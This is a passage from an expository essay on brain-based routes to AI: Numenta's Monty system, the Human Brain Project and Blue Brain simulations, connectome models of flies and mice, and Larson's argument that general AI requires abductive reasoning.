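A small group at Numenta began turning the theory into software in 2021 and has since become a non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project. In its white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the group promises a platform for AI and robotics built on the brain's principles and says it will play "an ever-increasing role in the future". The first system is called Monty, after Mountcastle. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues report its first measured results in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025).

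The researchers tested Monty on a standard set of 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty examines a small patch of an object at a time through a simulated camera that also measures depth. In one version the camera pivots like an eye, and in the other it follows the surface like a finger but also detects colour. During learning, the researchers showed Monty each object in 14 orientations and told it which object it was seeing and in which orientation.

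To recognise an object, Monty keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, an orientation, a location on that object and a score. When the sensor moves by v, Monty updates the location x in each hypothesis:

new x = old x + R⁻¹v

R is the rotation in the hypothesis, so R⁻¹v is the same movement in the object's own coordinates. Monty then compares what it senses with what it has stored near that location. A match raises the hypothesis's score, and a mismatch in the direction the surface faces or the directions along which it curves lowers it. A mismatch in colour doesn't lower the score, because a mug can be any colour. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest, or returns the highest-scoring one after a fixed number of steps. If it cannot distinguish between several orientations of one object, it reports that the object is symmetrical.

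| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations seen in learning | 98.6% | 0° |
| With noise in the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface an identical blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty had not encountered the noise or the blue surfaces before. Its accuracy in the last condition is good evidence that it relies on shape, whereas image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture.

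Monty can also choose where to look. If its two best hypotheses are a mug and a soup tin, it lines up the stored models, finds the point on the mug that lies farthest from any point on the tin, which is on the handle, and moves there. This helped the finger-like version only a little, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the median number of steps to reach a confident identification from 30 to 28. Voting helped more. As the researchers added modules, each with its own patch of the image, Monty needed far fewer steps and stayed about as accurate.

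The comparison with deep learning attracted the most interest. The researchers trained vision transformers, a type of neural network that processes images, on the same objects. After a single view of each object, Monty named the object correctly in about half of new views, against about 30% for a network trained from scratch. A network pre-trained on 14 million images matched Monty at naming objects, but not at judging their orientation. When the researchers taught the objects one at a time, the pre-trained network overwrote what it had learned about earlier objects, while Monty forgot very little. They estimate that Monty's training took 528 million times less computation than the pre-trained network's.

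*Major Milestone Alert*, an announcement on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, says more simply that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more careful, and says it does not aim to show that Monty is superior to all learning systems. Nearly all the computation in the 528 million figure went into the earlier training on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories. Engineers can reuse that training for other tasks. Teaching a network one object at a time without reviewing the old ones is close to the worst case for it, and engineers usually mix in earlier examples. The weakness is still real, because people do learn one thing at a time.

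Monty was tested only on single, stationary objects, and the depth camera supplied their exact shape. The paper acknowledges that Monty does not yet model objects that move or behave, or objects made of other objects, and that it has no policy for changing the world around it. The computation needed to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. This is narrow AI by any ordinary definition. The results make a good case for reference frames as a way to learn shapes from few examples. But Dreyfus's comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon applies here, because success at this task is not a real first step towards general intelligence.

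Work since then has added more theory than test results. In *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), a meeting recorded in January, the Thousand Brains Project team discusses whether to write a paper on objects made of other objects or spend the time developing Monty. The August revision of the theory paper still lists learning such objects among the ideas that nobody has tested in a computational model.

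An outside paper from May 2026, *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, points to another gap. Monty tracks how far its sensor has moved but doesn't store the order in which it sensed features, so it accumulates the same evidence whether the sensor slides from a smooth part to an edge or back again. This hardly matters for a cup, which is the same in either direction, but it would matter for a tune or a sentence. Storing sequences was one of the four properties of memory that Hawkins began with.

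### Kassan on complexity, Larson on hypotheses

The computer scientist Peter Kassan made an early attack in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for Skeptic magazine. He opens with the launch of Numenta and objects that Hawkins does not know what to build, because nobody has a unifying theory of how the brain works. He adds that scientists' understanding of even basic facts kept changing. Over thirty years, he writes, the estimated number of neurons had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and researchers had learned that glial cells do more than hold the brain together.

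Kassan then tries to measure how far away a machine brain is. He assumes that the cortex has a thousand trillion synapses, each needing at least 10,000 numbers to describe, and compares it with a typical artificial network, which he credits with at most 17 million connections. By this measure, the cortex is 600 billion times more complicated. But a network with three layers of 64 units, with the last layer also connected to itself, has about 12,000 connections, not 17 million. He seems to have multiplied four 64s together instead of adding up the connections. On his own assumptions, the gap was therefore even larger than he thought. However, networks were small at the time. The vision transformer in the Monty experiments has 86 million adjustable numbers, and current language models are far larger.

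More fundamentally, Kassan's forecast of failure counts what a system could learn as code that programmers must write. He argues that if each synapse needs a line of code, a program for the cortex would be 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows and would contain about 20 trillion errors, so the chance of finishing it is effectively zero. He admits that the program might be quite simple, with all the complexity in the data, but dismisses the distinction as unimportant. It is crucial for a system that learns, because programmers write a short procedure and training sets the weights. Kassan's figures also apply mainly to attempts to copy the brain in detail. Hawkins wanted to copy its principles and leave out most of the biology, and Monty needed only about 4 million adjustable numbers to store all 77 objects.

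His first objection is stronger than his arithmetic. Since 2004, Hawkins has changed his account of what a column does, and the 2025 paper assigns functions to several kinds of connection that earlier versions left unexplained. Researchers may reasonably revise a theory in this way, but the changes suggest that the 2005 announcement was premature.

Larson criticises such theories in a chapter called "Neocortical theories of human intelligence", which comes after one called "AI mythology invades neuroscience". The order reflects a suspicion that people take ideas from computing, present them as discoveries about the brain, and then bring them back to computing. This is a fair description of Kurzweil, who had his Markov models before his theory of the brain. It fits Hawkins less well, because he starts from anatomy and makes claims about particular layers of cells.

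Larson's main argument against present AI concerns inference, and it bears on both theories. As Mind Matters summarises it, a puzzling fact has a virtually infinite number of possible explanations, people somehow pick out the relevant ones, and nobody knows how to make a computer do so. Kurzweil's recognisers and Hawkins's columns match sensory input to stored patterns. Suppose you come home to find a broken cup on the floor, an open window and a nervous cat. Matching patterns lets you recognise all three, but you still have to think of what broke the cup, which might be the cat, the wind or a passing lorry that shook the shelf.

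### Whether a uniform cortex would explain inference

Both theories do include some inference. Kurzweil's word recogniser infers a letter from its context. Monty goes further, since it tracks rival explanations of what it senses, computes where they would differ and looks there. But it draws its candidates from a list of 77 objects, and it would have to learn any other object before it could name it. Larson asks where a new candidate comes from, which a longer list or a faster search would not explain.

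Hawkins's answer is that people think about abstract things with the same equipment. In his theory, as Leadholm and colleagues describe it, columns represent all objects in reference frames, including abstract concepts of society and mathematics. Reasoning would then be a kind of movement. A mathematician would pass from one expression to the next as a finger passes from the rim of a cup to the handle, and the columns would predict what comes next. Combining stored models might also produce new hypotheses, since someone with models of a cat, a shelf and a falling object could put them together into an event nobody saw. This is plausible, but the published account does not yet explain how it would work. In that account, a column learns that a cup has a logo by looking at a cup with a logo. There is no explanation of how it would guess at one it had never seen, or why it would prefer the cat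 to the lorry as the explanation.

The uniformity of the cortex cannot fill that gap, even if Mountcastle was right about it. The memory chips in a computer are also uniform, and an engineer can't work out from their uniformity which program is running. Other mammals have a neocortex too, and Kassan points out that some have brains as large as ours or larger without showing human-level intelligence. Size isn't a perfect measure, since an elephant's cortex is bigger than a person's but has fewer neurons. The difference may come from the number of columns, how they are connected, or language. Any of these would add something to the theory, and a supporter who appeals to the number of columns would then have to explain why more of them should produce new hypotheses as well as sharper perception.

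Hawkins and his colleagues do not reply to Larson or Kassan by name, but they agree with much of the case against present methods. *A Thousand Brains* has a chapter on why there is no "I" in AI. In their view, deep learning learns passively from huge collections of text and images, whereas a child learns by moving and touching. It doesn't build structured models of objects, and it generalises poorly to cases unlike its training data. It also adjusts weights throughout the network to reduce an overall error, which is why learning something new can damage what it learned before. Hawkins's group would give every level of the system information about movement, use hierarchy to represent how things are arranged, and confine each change to the part of memory in use. Unlike Larson, who thinks nobody has a theory of the missing ingredient, Hawkins thinks he has most of one.

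Language models make that reply harder to defend. They have no columns or reference frames of the kind Hawkins describes, most of them learned from text first, and they now solve problems in mathematics and programming that Monty cannot represent. If intelligence requires models built through movement, as Hawkins claims, he has to explain why systems without them have made so much progress in subjects he says people handle with reference frames. He could answer that people had already worked out those structures and written them down, and that a machine that has to learn about the world for itself will still need columns of some kind. The fairest tests of that answer are physical, such as asking a robot to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

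## Attempts to simulate a brain neuron by neuron

Hawkins and Kurzweil wanted to work out what the neocortex does without reproducing most of its biology. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed to simulate that biology. His team would measure the parts of a brain, including the shapes of its neurons, their electrical behaviour and how they connect, and combine them in a simulation on a supercomputer. Higher functions such as perception and memory should then emerge from the parts working together. Researchers use the term "brain emulation" for a copy faithful enough to behave like the original brain.

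Larson's essay *Big Neuroscience* (2015), written six years before his book, sets out the case for this approach before attacking it. In 2010 alone, neuroscientists published more than 60,000 papers with "brain" in the title, and Markram thought the field had become hopelessly fragmented. A simulation would force the field's findings to fit together. The approach also assumes that intelligence comes from the interaction of neurons and synapses. If so, a good enough copy will be intelligent even if its builders don't understand why. This matters for general AI because Larson thinks nobody has a theory of how people form hypotheses, and an emulation would not need one.

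### Ten years to a human brain

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rat's cortical column on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. In his 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he called this work a proof of concept and said he was scaling it up to the human brain. Noah Hutton's documentary *In Silico* (Film Platform, 2024) includes his promise that this could be done within ten years and that a hologram would then address the conference. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, he also suggested that the model might be conscious, speed up drug discovery and lead to robots with some intelligence.

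Many neuroscientists doubted Markram, but in January 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each to receive about €1 billion over ten years. A secret jury of 25 experts, mostly from other fields, made the choice. Christoph Ebell, later the project's executive director, said that politicians wanted to help European industry catch up and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear".

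The Human Brain Project received much less than that. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a 2023 Nature article, puts the final total at €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Some official accounts describe the full amount as EU money, but the project's own brochure, *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), says the total includes contributions from partners.

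Blue Brain published its main result in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). Nobody had measured every neuron and connection in the piece of cortex it describes, so the team worked out rules from a sample and used them to fill in the rest. The team placed digital neurons in a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres and let synapses form where their branches came close together, within limits taken from real tissue. The resulting circuit had about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections between them, made up of 37 million synapses. When the team ran it, the circuit reproduced the results of a range of laboratory experiments. It also switched sharply between a state in which the neurons fired together and one in which they did not.

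The reconstruction was serious neuroscience, but it covered only about 0.015% of a rat's roughly 200 million neurons. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as the reconstruction. Four years later, the ten years ended without a hologram. The science journalist Ed Yong, in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), reports Markram's later explanation that he had never meant the simulation to do very much, only to be a test bed where scientists could try out ideas without experimenting on an animal. Markram also said that political resistance had slowed the project down.

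### The cat brain

Markram had himself attacked a rival for overclaiming. In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. The simulation had 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses, according to the paper's title, and ran on a Blue Gene machine with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The work won the Gordon Bell prize for high-performance computing. Terry Sejnowski recounts in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that Markram called the paper a "hoax" and a "scam" in an open letter to IBM.

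Arithmetic helps explain his anger. If 144 terabytes had to hold 10¹³ synapses, each synapse could have about 14 bytes, enough for three or four numbers. Kassan had assumed that describing a synapse would take at least 10,000. Modha's simulation was similar in size to a cat's cortex. The prize recognised his team's achievement in computing, but did not show that the program could do anything a cat can do. Markram's objection also applies to his own work because, as Larson points out, Blue Brain's neurons are simplified too. Neither man could say how much simplification was too much, because neither had a theory of which details matter.

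### Larson's case in "Big Neuroscience"

To show why data need a theory, Larson borrows an analogy from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Wood usually floats on water and iron usually sinks, but a waterlogged wooden coffin sinks and a hollow iron sphere floats. Physicists explain all four cases with specific gravity, the density of an object relative to that of water. Nobody could read that concept off a list of things that floated and sank, however long the list. Larson thinks neuroscience similarly has data but no theory to make sense of them, and he says nearly every neuroscientist, including Markram, admits this.

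The analogy is a good argument against the idea that more data will produce an explanation, but a weaker one against simulation. Suppose an engineer simulated the forces between every molecule in an iron sphere and the water around it. If the simulated forces were right, the sphere would float, even if the engineer had never heard of specific gravity. Markram could therefore have copied a brain without explaining it, but he needed an accurate account of its parts.

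Larson goes on to question whether he had one. Blue Brain's neurons rely on equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which treat a neuron's membrane as an electrical circuit. Charged atoms, or ions, pass through channels in the membrane, and each channel has gates that open and close as the voltage changes. For potassium, the equations are:

current = g × n⁴ × (V − E)

rate of change of n = α(1 − n) − βn

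Here V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which potassium stops flowing, and g is the largest conductance the channels can have. The variable n is the probability that one gate is open, and α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close. A channel conducts only when all four of its gates are open, so n is raised to the fourth power. When n is 0.5, about 6% of the channels conduct. Similar terms for sodium and leakage complete the model, which can produce the sharp pulse a neuron sends down its fibre.

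Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen some of these numbers and exponents because they fitted the measurements, and they said so. Larson calls the choices "parametric fudges", and describes how the Human Brain Project added more of them:

1. Researchers search a published paper for the numbers that describe an ion channel.
2. The paper often prints a curve without its equation, so they use software to turn the picture of the curve back into a formula.
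3. A second program uses the result to simulate the neuron.
4. The first simulation is usually wrong, so they adjust the numbers until it matches the experiment.

He calls this "double fudging", because the project adjusts numbers within a model that had already been adjusted to fit. He is right to be suspicious, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any experiment. But fitting is legitimate if the model then predicts something it was not fitted to. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to measurements made with the voltage held fixed, then calculated how fast a pulse would travel along a squid's nerve fibre. They got 18.8 metres a second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The 2015 reconstruction paper similarly claims that the simulated circuit reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". The team had fitted the individual neurons beforehand, but did not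 then adjust the circuit to get those results. Larson's essay came out a few months before that paper, and it doesn't discuss how to tell whether a fit is legitimate.

### The 80% figure and how errors add up

Nobody can measure every synapse in a living brain, so the project had to predict many of them. Larson says Markram used machine learning to predict unknown connections with nearly 80% accuracy. Larson finds an error rate of two in ten ominous for anyone trying to copy a human brain.

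The paper he cites reports something different. Hill, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical connectivity provides a sufficient foundation for specific functional connectivity*, asked whether neurons need chemical signals to find their particular partners, or whether synapses mostly form where branches happen to meet. They digitised 298 rat neurons and used them to build a model circuit, with neurons placed at random within their proper layers. They then compared the places where branches came close together with the positions of synapses in 90 real connections. They used no machine learning. On average, the predicted and real distributions overlapped by 74%, and the averages for one type of connection came close to 80%.

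The overlap measures how well the model predicts where synapses tend to be, not whether particular pairs of neurons are connected, so an overlap of 80% does not mean that one connection in five is wrong. Suppose that 50% of the real synapses lie on the near part of a branch, 30% in the middle and 20% at the far end, and that the model predicts 30%, 40% and 30%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller number in each pair, 30 + 30 + 20, or 80%. Larson may have confused the paper with another from the same group. *Combinatorial Expression Rules of Ion Channel Genes in Juvenile Rat* (Khazen, Hill and colleagues, 2012) did use machine learning and reported accuracies of 75% and 87%, but for predicting which ion-channel genes a neuron uses.

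His general worry, that errors in individual neurons will spread through the whole simulation, is still worth checking. Suppose each predicted connection has an 80% chance of being right, errors are independent, and some function depends on a chain of connections that must all be right. The chance that a chain of five is right is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For ten connections it is about 11%, and for twenty about 1%. On these assumptions, a simulated brain would fail at almost anything that takes many steps.

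But errors often don't accumulate like this. A cortical neuron adds up signals from thousands of others. If it has 1,000 equal inputs and each is wrong by about 20% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the total is wrong by only about 20% ÷ √1,000, or 0.6%. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if every connection is 20% too strong, the total is too, and after five such stages a signal could be about two and a half times too strong. Fitting a whole circuit to experiments can correct a shared error like this, but it can also hide one.

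Whether a simulation needs a brain's exact wiring also depends on what it is meant to reproduce. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* describes a later method for generating random versions of a mouse's cortical wiring that all follow the known statistics. No two real mice have identical wiring, yet both can see and walk. If a function depends only on the statistics, the exact placement of each connection doesn't matter. But a mouse's memory of where it found food probably depends on particular connections, and a statistical copy would lose it. The same may be true of most of what a person has learned. An emulation built from statistics might therefore resemble a brain that has never learned anything, and would have to be taught.

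### Emergence and swarms

Finally, the essay criticizes the hope that intelligence will emerge once the simulation is large enough. Larson describes this as a belief that, given enough data, something new is bound to turn up. Emergence does happen. The rat circuit, for example, switches between firing states, though no single neuron has such a switch. But "emergence" only means that the whole does something its parts do not. It gives no grounds for expecting a larger circuit to reason, and no estimate of how large the circuit would have to be.

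Larson also criticises how the project organised its researchers. Sean Hill, who led the 2012 study of synapses, hoped to have "swarms of scientists" attacking the big problems together. Larson replies that groups are good at optimising known quantities but poor at finding new ideas. He gives no evidence for this. The Human Genome Project succeeded with a large organised workforce, but its goal was well defined, and nobody has defined the goal of understanding the brain as clearly.

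### The open letter and the microprocessor

By the time Larson's essay appeared, the project was in open conflict with many of Europe's neuroscientists. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut most of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. That July, critics attacked both the science and the management in an open letter to the European Commission, which quickly gathered more than 800 signatures. A mediation committee of 27 scientists, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. It found that Markram sat on all the advisory boards and also reported to them. In 2015 the project replaced its three-person leadership with a larger board, restored the work on cognition and turned towards building software and databases.

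Some critics thought better management would not have been enough. They said that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would tell you little about the software running on it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of that argument in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They took the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose workings engineers understand completely, and simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the complete wiring and the state of every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist has for a brain. They then analysed the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience.

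In one test they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to small areas of a brain. Disabling some of them stopped Donkey Kong from starting but did not affect the other two games. Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, which one game happens to need at a critical moment, so it would be a mistake to conclude that these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. They also looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of whole regions of the chip. The methods found real structure, but they did not reveal how the chip processes information.

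Engineers designed the chip, and a single fault can stop it, whereas brains often survive the loss of many neurons. The methods of neuroscience might therefore work better on brains, which they were designed for. Still, the study is good evidence for Larson's view that complete data do not bring understanding. But the simulated chip did play the games, even though those methods could not explain the programs it ran. Hobbyists had made it by photographing a real chip, tracing its wiring and reproducing it in software. If a brain keeps its software in the strengths of its synapses, a sufficiently detailed copy of the hardware would include the software too.

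### What the Human Brain Project left behind

The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Its defenders say it had become a different project by then, and it did produce a fair amount. Its atlas maps about 200 structures of the human brain in three dimensions, and researchers have used it to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. Another group produced a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. In France, 356 people with epilepsy joined a trial of personalised brain models meant to help surgeons find where seizures begin. The data and software are available on the EBRAINS platform, which has since received further European funding.

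Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), who assessed the project for the European Commission, were enthusiastic about it. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, they count more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and credit the project with a new paradigm of "digital neuroscience". They also say it exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets, but the project had set those targets itself, and several concerned how many institutions used EBRAINS. But Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Nature's reporter that he saw "bits of the brain" rather than the brain, and Fred Wolf, who had left it, said that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough.

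The project's scientists also defended large simulations in principle, comparing them to weather forecasts, which calculate the weather across the globe from physics and chemistry at the scale of neighbourhoods. The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall replied in Yong's article that weather isn't about anything but itself, whereas a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body through it. This is a good objection to simulating a brain in isolation, but connecting the simulation to a real or simulated body could answer it. Some of the project's researchers had begun to do that with robots.

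### Flies and mice

Better results have come from simulating smaller brains and from using actual wiring. A connectome is a map of all the neurons and synapses in a brain or part of one. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use machine learning to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Biologists have had the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, but still can't simulate everything the worm does. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, warned that a wiring map leaves out a great deal, such as the mix of ion channels in each neuron and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. A model based on the map alone might therefore be severely limited.

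The first tests on a whole fly brain went better than that warning might suggest. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the chemical a neuron released determined whether it excited or inhibited the next one. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some of the predictions by using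 light to switch on the same neurons in living flies.

This partly supports Markram. Copying the wiring reproduced some feeding behaviour that the researchers had not programmed into the model. But they left out nearly all the detail he had thought necessary, including the shapes of the neurons and their individual ion channels. The model also doesn't learn, and it is inactive until stimulated.

A second fly model, described by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), needed more theory. The researchers had the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits but did not know how strong the connections were. They assumed that the circuits exist to detect movement, and trained the network to do so while keeping its wiring fixed. The trained network's activity agreed with what many earlier experiments had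 found in real neurons. Much as Larson would have expected, the model needed a hypothesis about the circuits' purpose to make up for the missing connection strengths.

Fairhall described the plan of MICrONS, a 100-million-dollar American programme, to record the activity of a small patch of visual cortex in a living mouse and then map its wiring. The results, published in 2025, cover about a cubic millimetre with some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. They confirm that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Later that year, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Computers can therefore now handle a simulation of that size, but nobody has shown that the simulated cortex can do what a mouse's cortex does.

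### What this means for AI

Most of these results would be useful even if nobody ever built an intelligent machine. A model that helps a surgeon find the source of a seizure is valuable in medicine, and researchers already use the fly connectome as a standard tool for studying behaviour. But neither can solve a problem that its makers could not. The Human Brain Project results closest to AI are probably SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two computing systems modelled on the brain and designed to run networks of neurons with little energy. They might make some AI cheaper to run, but someone would still have to develop the AI.

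Researchers who want a simulated brain to perform tasks have usually designed it around those tasks. Chris Eliasmith's Spaun, which Yong contrasts with Markram's work, has 2.5 million simplified neurons and can do simple arithmetic and solve basic reasoning problems. Its designers decided what each part should do and then worked out how neurons could do it. The 2015 rat circuit has much more realistic neurons but performs no tasks.

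If people form hypotheses with their neurons, then a perfect emulation of a brain would look at the broken cup and the open window and think of the cat, though its builders might not know how. Larson can accept this, since he grants that general AI may be possible. His essay disputes that anyone can make such a copy without a theory of what to copy, and the record so far supports him. The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole brain anyone has mapped synapse by synapse, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. But language models don't depend on closing that gap, so Markram's missed date is poor evidence about how far their methods can go.

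## Larson's argument against the inevitability of general AI

Larson objected to Markram that nobody can copy a brain without a theory of what to copy. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* he makes a similar objection to AI as a whole. People constantly guess at explanations for what they see, and he argues that nobody knows how to write a program that guesses the way they do. He first tries to explain why so few researchers have noticed this gap, blaming a mistake about intelligence that he traces to Alan Turing.

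### The intelligence error

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity, which arranges the steps of a proof, and intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning. Larson argues that Turing later left intuition out of his account and treated intelligence as a kind of problem-solving that a machine could do. Larson calls this the "intelligence error", which The New Atlantis describes as the belief that human intelligence reduces entirely to calculation and problem-solving.

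This belief leaves out the work people do to make a problem small enough for a machine to solve, as Turing's war work at Bletchley Park shows. He helped design the bombe, a machine that searched for the settings of Germany's Enigma cipher machines. The search could not start until a codebreaker had guessed a phrase that the message probably contained, such as the standard opening of a weather report.

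Larson finds the same error in current work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines an intelligent agent as a process that turns a stream of perceptions into a stream of actions to achieve an objective. Larson objects that this covers both Einstein rethinking physics and a daisy turning to the sun. Covering both doesn't make the definition wrong, since it can allow for enormous differences of degree. The reviewer at The New Atlantis makes the better objection that Russell takes the objective as given, whereas people discover, question and choose theirs.

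Larson still accepts Turing's test. He told FARSIGHT that a machine able to hold a real conversation would convince him. He rejects only the tricks people have used to pass the test, such as those behind Eugene Goostman, a chatbot he calls a fraud. In 2014, after five-minute conversations, it persuaded a third of the judges at a Royal Society event that it was human. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges excused its poor English and its habit of changing the subject.

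### Machines that improve themselves

I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, reasoned from the same view of intelligence. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and Nick Bostrom and other writers on superintelligence have since developed the idea.

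Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After fifty generations, intelligence will have multiplied by about 117 (1.1⁵⁰). But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%. I. J. Good assumed without evidence that the gains would not shrink in this way.

Larson doubts that intelligence is a quantity of this kind. He argues that people have general intelligence but have never designed anything more intelligent than themselves, and that to do so they would first have to understand how their own minds work. He also quotes François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher who regards the brain as one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. If Chollet is right, a machine that rewrote its own program would be improving only one piece. Good's argument starts from a machine that already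 outdoes people at everything, so it cannot show that anyone will build one.

Kurzweil fills that gap with his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology advances exponentially. Law & Liberty's *Artificial Unintelligence* agrees with Larson that this is not a real law. Even if the trend continued, it would produce faster computers, and Larson thinks machine learning would remain inadequate no matter how fast computers became.

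Larson is less convincing about the scenario in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns everyone into paperclips. He told FARSIGHT that this is a contradiction, because a machine with general intelligence would realise that its makers didn't want that. But a machine could understand what its makers wanted and still have no reason to care.

### Peirce's bag of beans

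Larson takes his account of the missing kind of reasoning from Charles Sanders Peirce, a 19th-century American philosopher and scientist. Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference by reordering the same three statements about a bag of beans:

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in the bag is white. This handful came out of the bag. | This handful is white. |
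| Induction | This handful came out of the bag. This handful is white. | Every bean in the bag is white. |
| Abduction | Every bean in the bag is white. This handful is white. | This handful came out of the bag. |

Only the deduction is certain. The induction could be wrong because the next bean out of the bag might be black, but it becomes safer as you draw more white ones. Drawing more white beans doesn't help the abduction in the same way, because the handful may still have come from another bag.

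Logicians call the pattern in the last row "affirming the consequent", and it is a fallacy if anyone presents the conclusion as certain. The reviewer at Law & Liberty suggests that computers can't do abduction because they are tied to valid deduction. That can't be the difficulty, since any programmer could write a rule that infers from white beans that they came from this bag. The hard part is knowing which bag to consider, which is already given in Peirce's example. In real life the beans could have come from a shop, a neighbour or a child's art project, and we have no list of possible sources to choose from.

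Peirce later described abduction more generally. You observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. This describes when a guess is worth pursuing, but it doesn't explain how anyone thought of A, which already appears in the premises.

Larson gives examples from science and fiction. Most astronomers before Copernicus put the earth at the centre and used complicated models to explain observations that did not seem to fit. Copernicus put the sun there instead, at first with little extra data or predictive success to support him. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", the police are baffled by two brutal killings in a house where the money is untouched and witnesses heard a voice in a language they couldn't identify. The detective Dupin guesses that the killer was an orangutan. He was not following a rule,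 and he had no similar earlier murders to generalise from.

### Why language needs guessing

Larson follows Peirce in thinking that people make such guesses all day, and he takes most of his evidence from language, his own field. Grammar gives only part of a sentence's meaning. A listener must also work out what the words mean in context and what the speaker is trying to achieve.

One of Larson's examples comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, who pointed out that "the box is in the pen" would defeat a translation program. *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) explains that people know a box is bigger than a biro, so they take the pen to be an enclosure. When Broad was writing, Google Translate still translated "pen" as *stylo*, the French word for the writing instrument. The New Atlantis adds a sentence from the philosopher John Haugeland, "I left my raincoat in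 the bathtub, because it was still wet." Most readers don't notice that "it" could mean the bathtub, because nobody would leave a raincoat in a bathtub because the bathtub was wet.

The Independent Institute's reviewer thinks Larson's best chapter is the one that examines the deductions, inductions and abductions involved in understanding a mundane story about a man buying groceries. The same exercise works with almost any story of this kind, such as one in which a man fills a basket, reaches the till, pats his pockets, goes red and hurries out to his car.

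- By deduction, a reader knows that the man was inside the shop, because the till is inside the shop.
- By induction, the reader expects him to pay, because people who take a full basket to a till usually do.
- By abduction, the reader guesses that he left his wallet in the car, although the story never mentions a wallet.

If the next sentence has him return wearing his reading glasses, the reader gives up the missing-wallet explanation and supposes that he couldn't read the card machine. In a valid deduction, by contrast, adding premises cannot undo the conclusion. A program trained on thousands of shopping stories might well learn that people who pat their pockets at a till have usually lost a wallet. Larson would call this induction and expect it to fail when a story took an unfamiliar turn. He told FARSIGHT that induction can't handle novelty because it depends on prior observation.

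This is also why he gives little weight to victories at games. The rules of chess and Go define the legal moves and what counts as winning, so a program never has to work out what kind of situation it is in. A pedestrian in Manhattan has no list of what might happen at the next corner. Larson writes that Manhattan is not even a scaled-up version of Atari or Go, so he thinks mastering harder games doesn't bring a program closer to being able to cross a street.

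### The argument step by step

The argument of the book can be set out in five steps:

1. General intelligence needs abduction.
2. Symbolic AI works by deduction, and machine learning works by induction.
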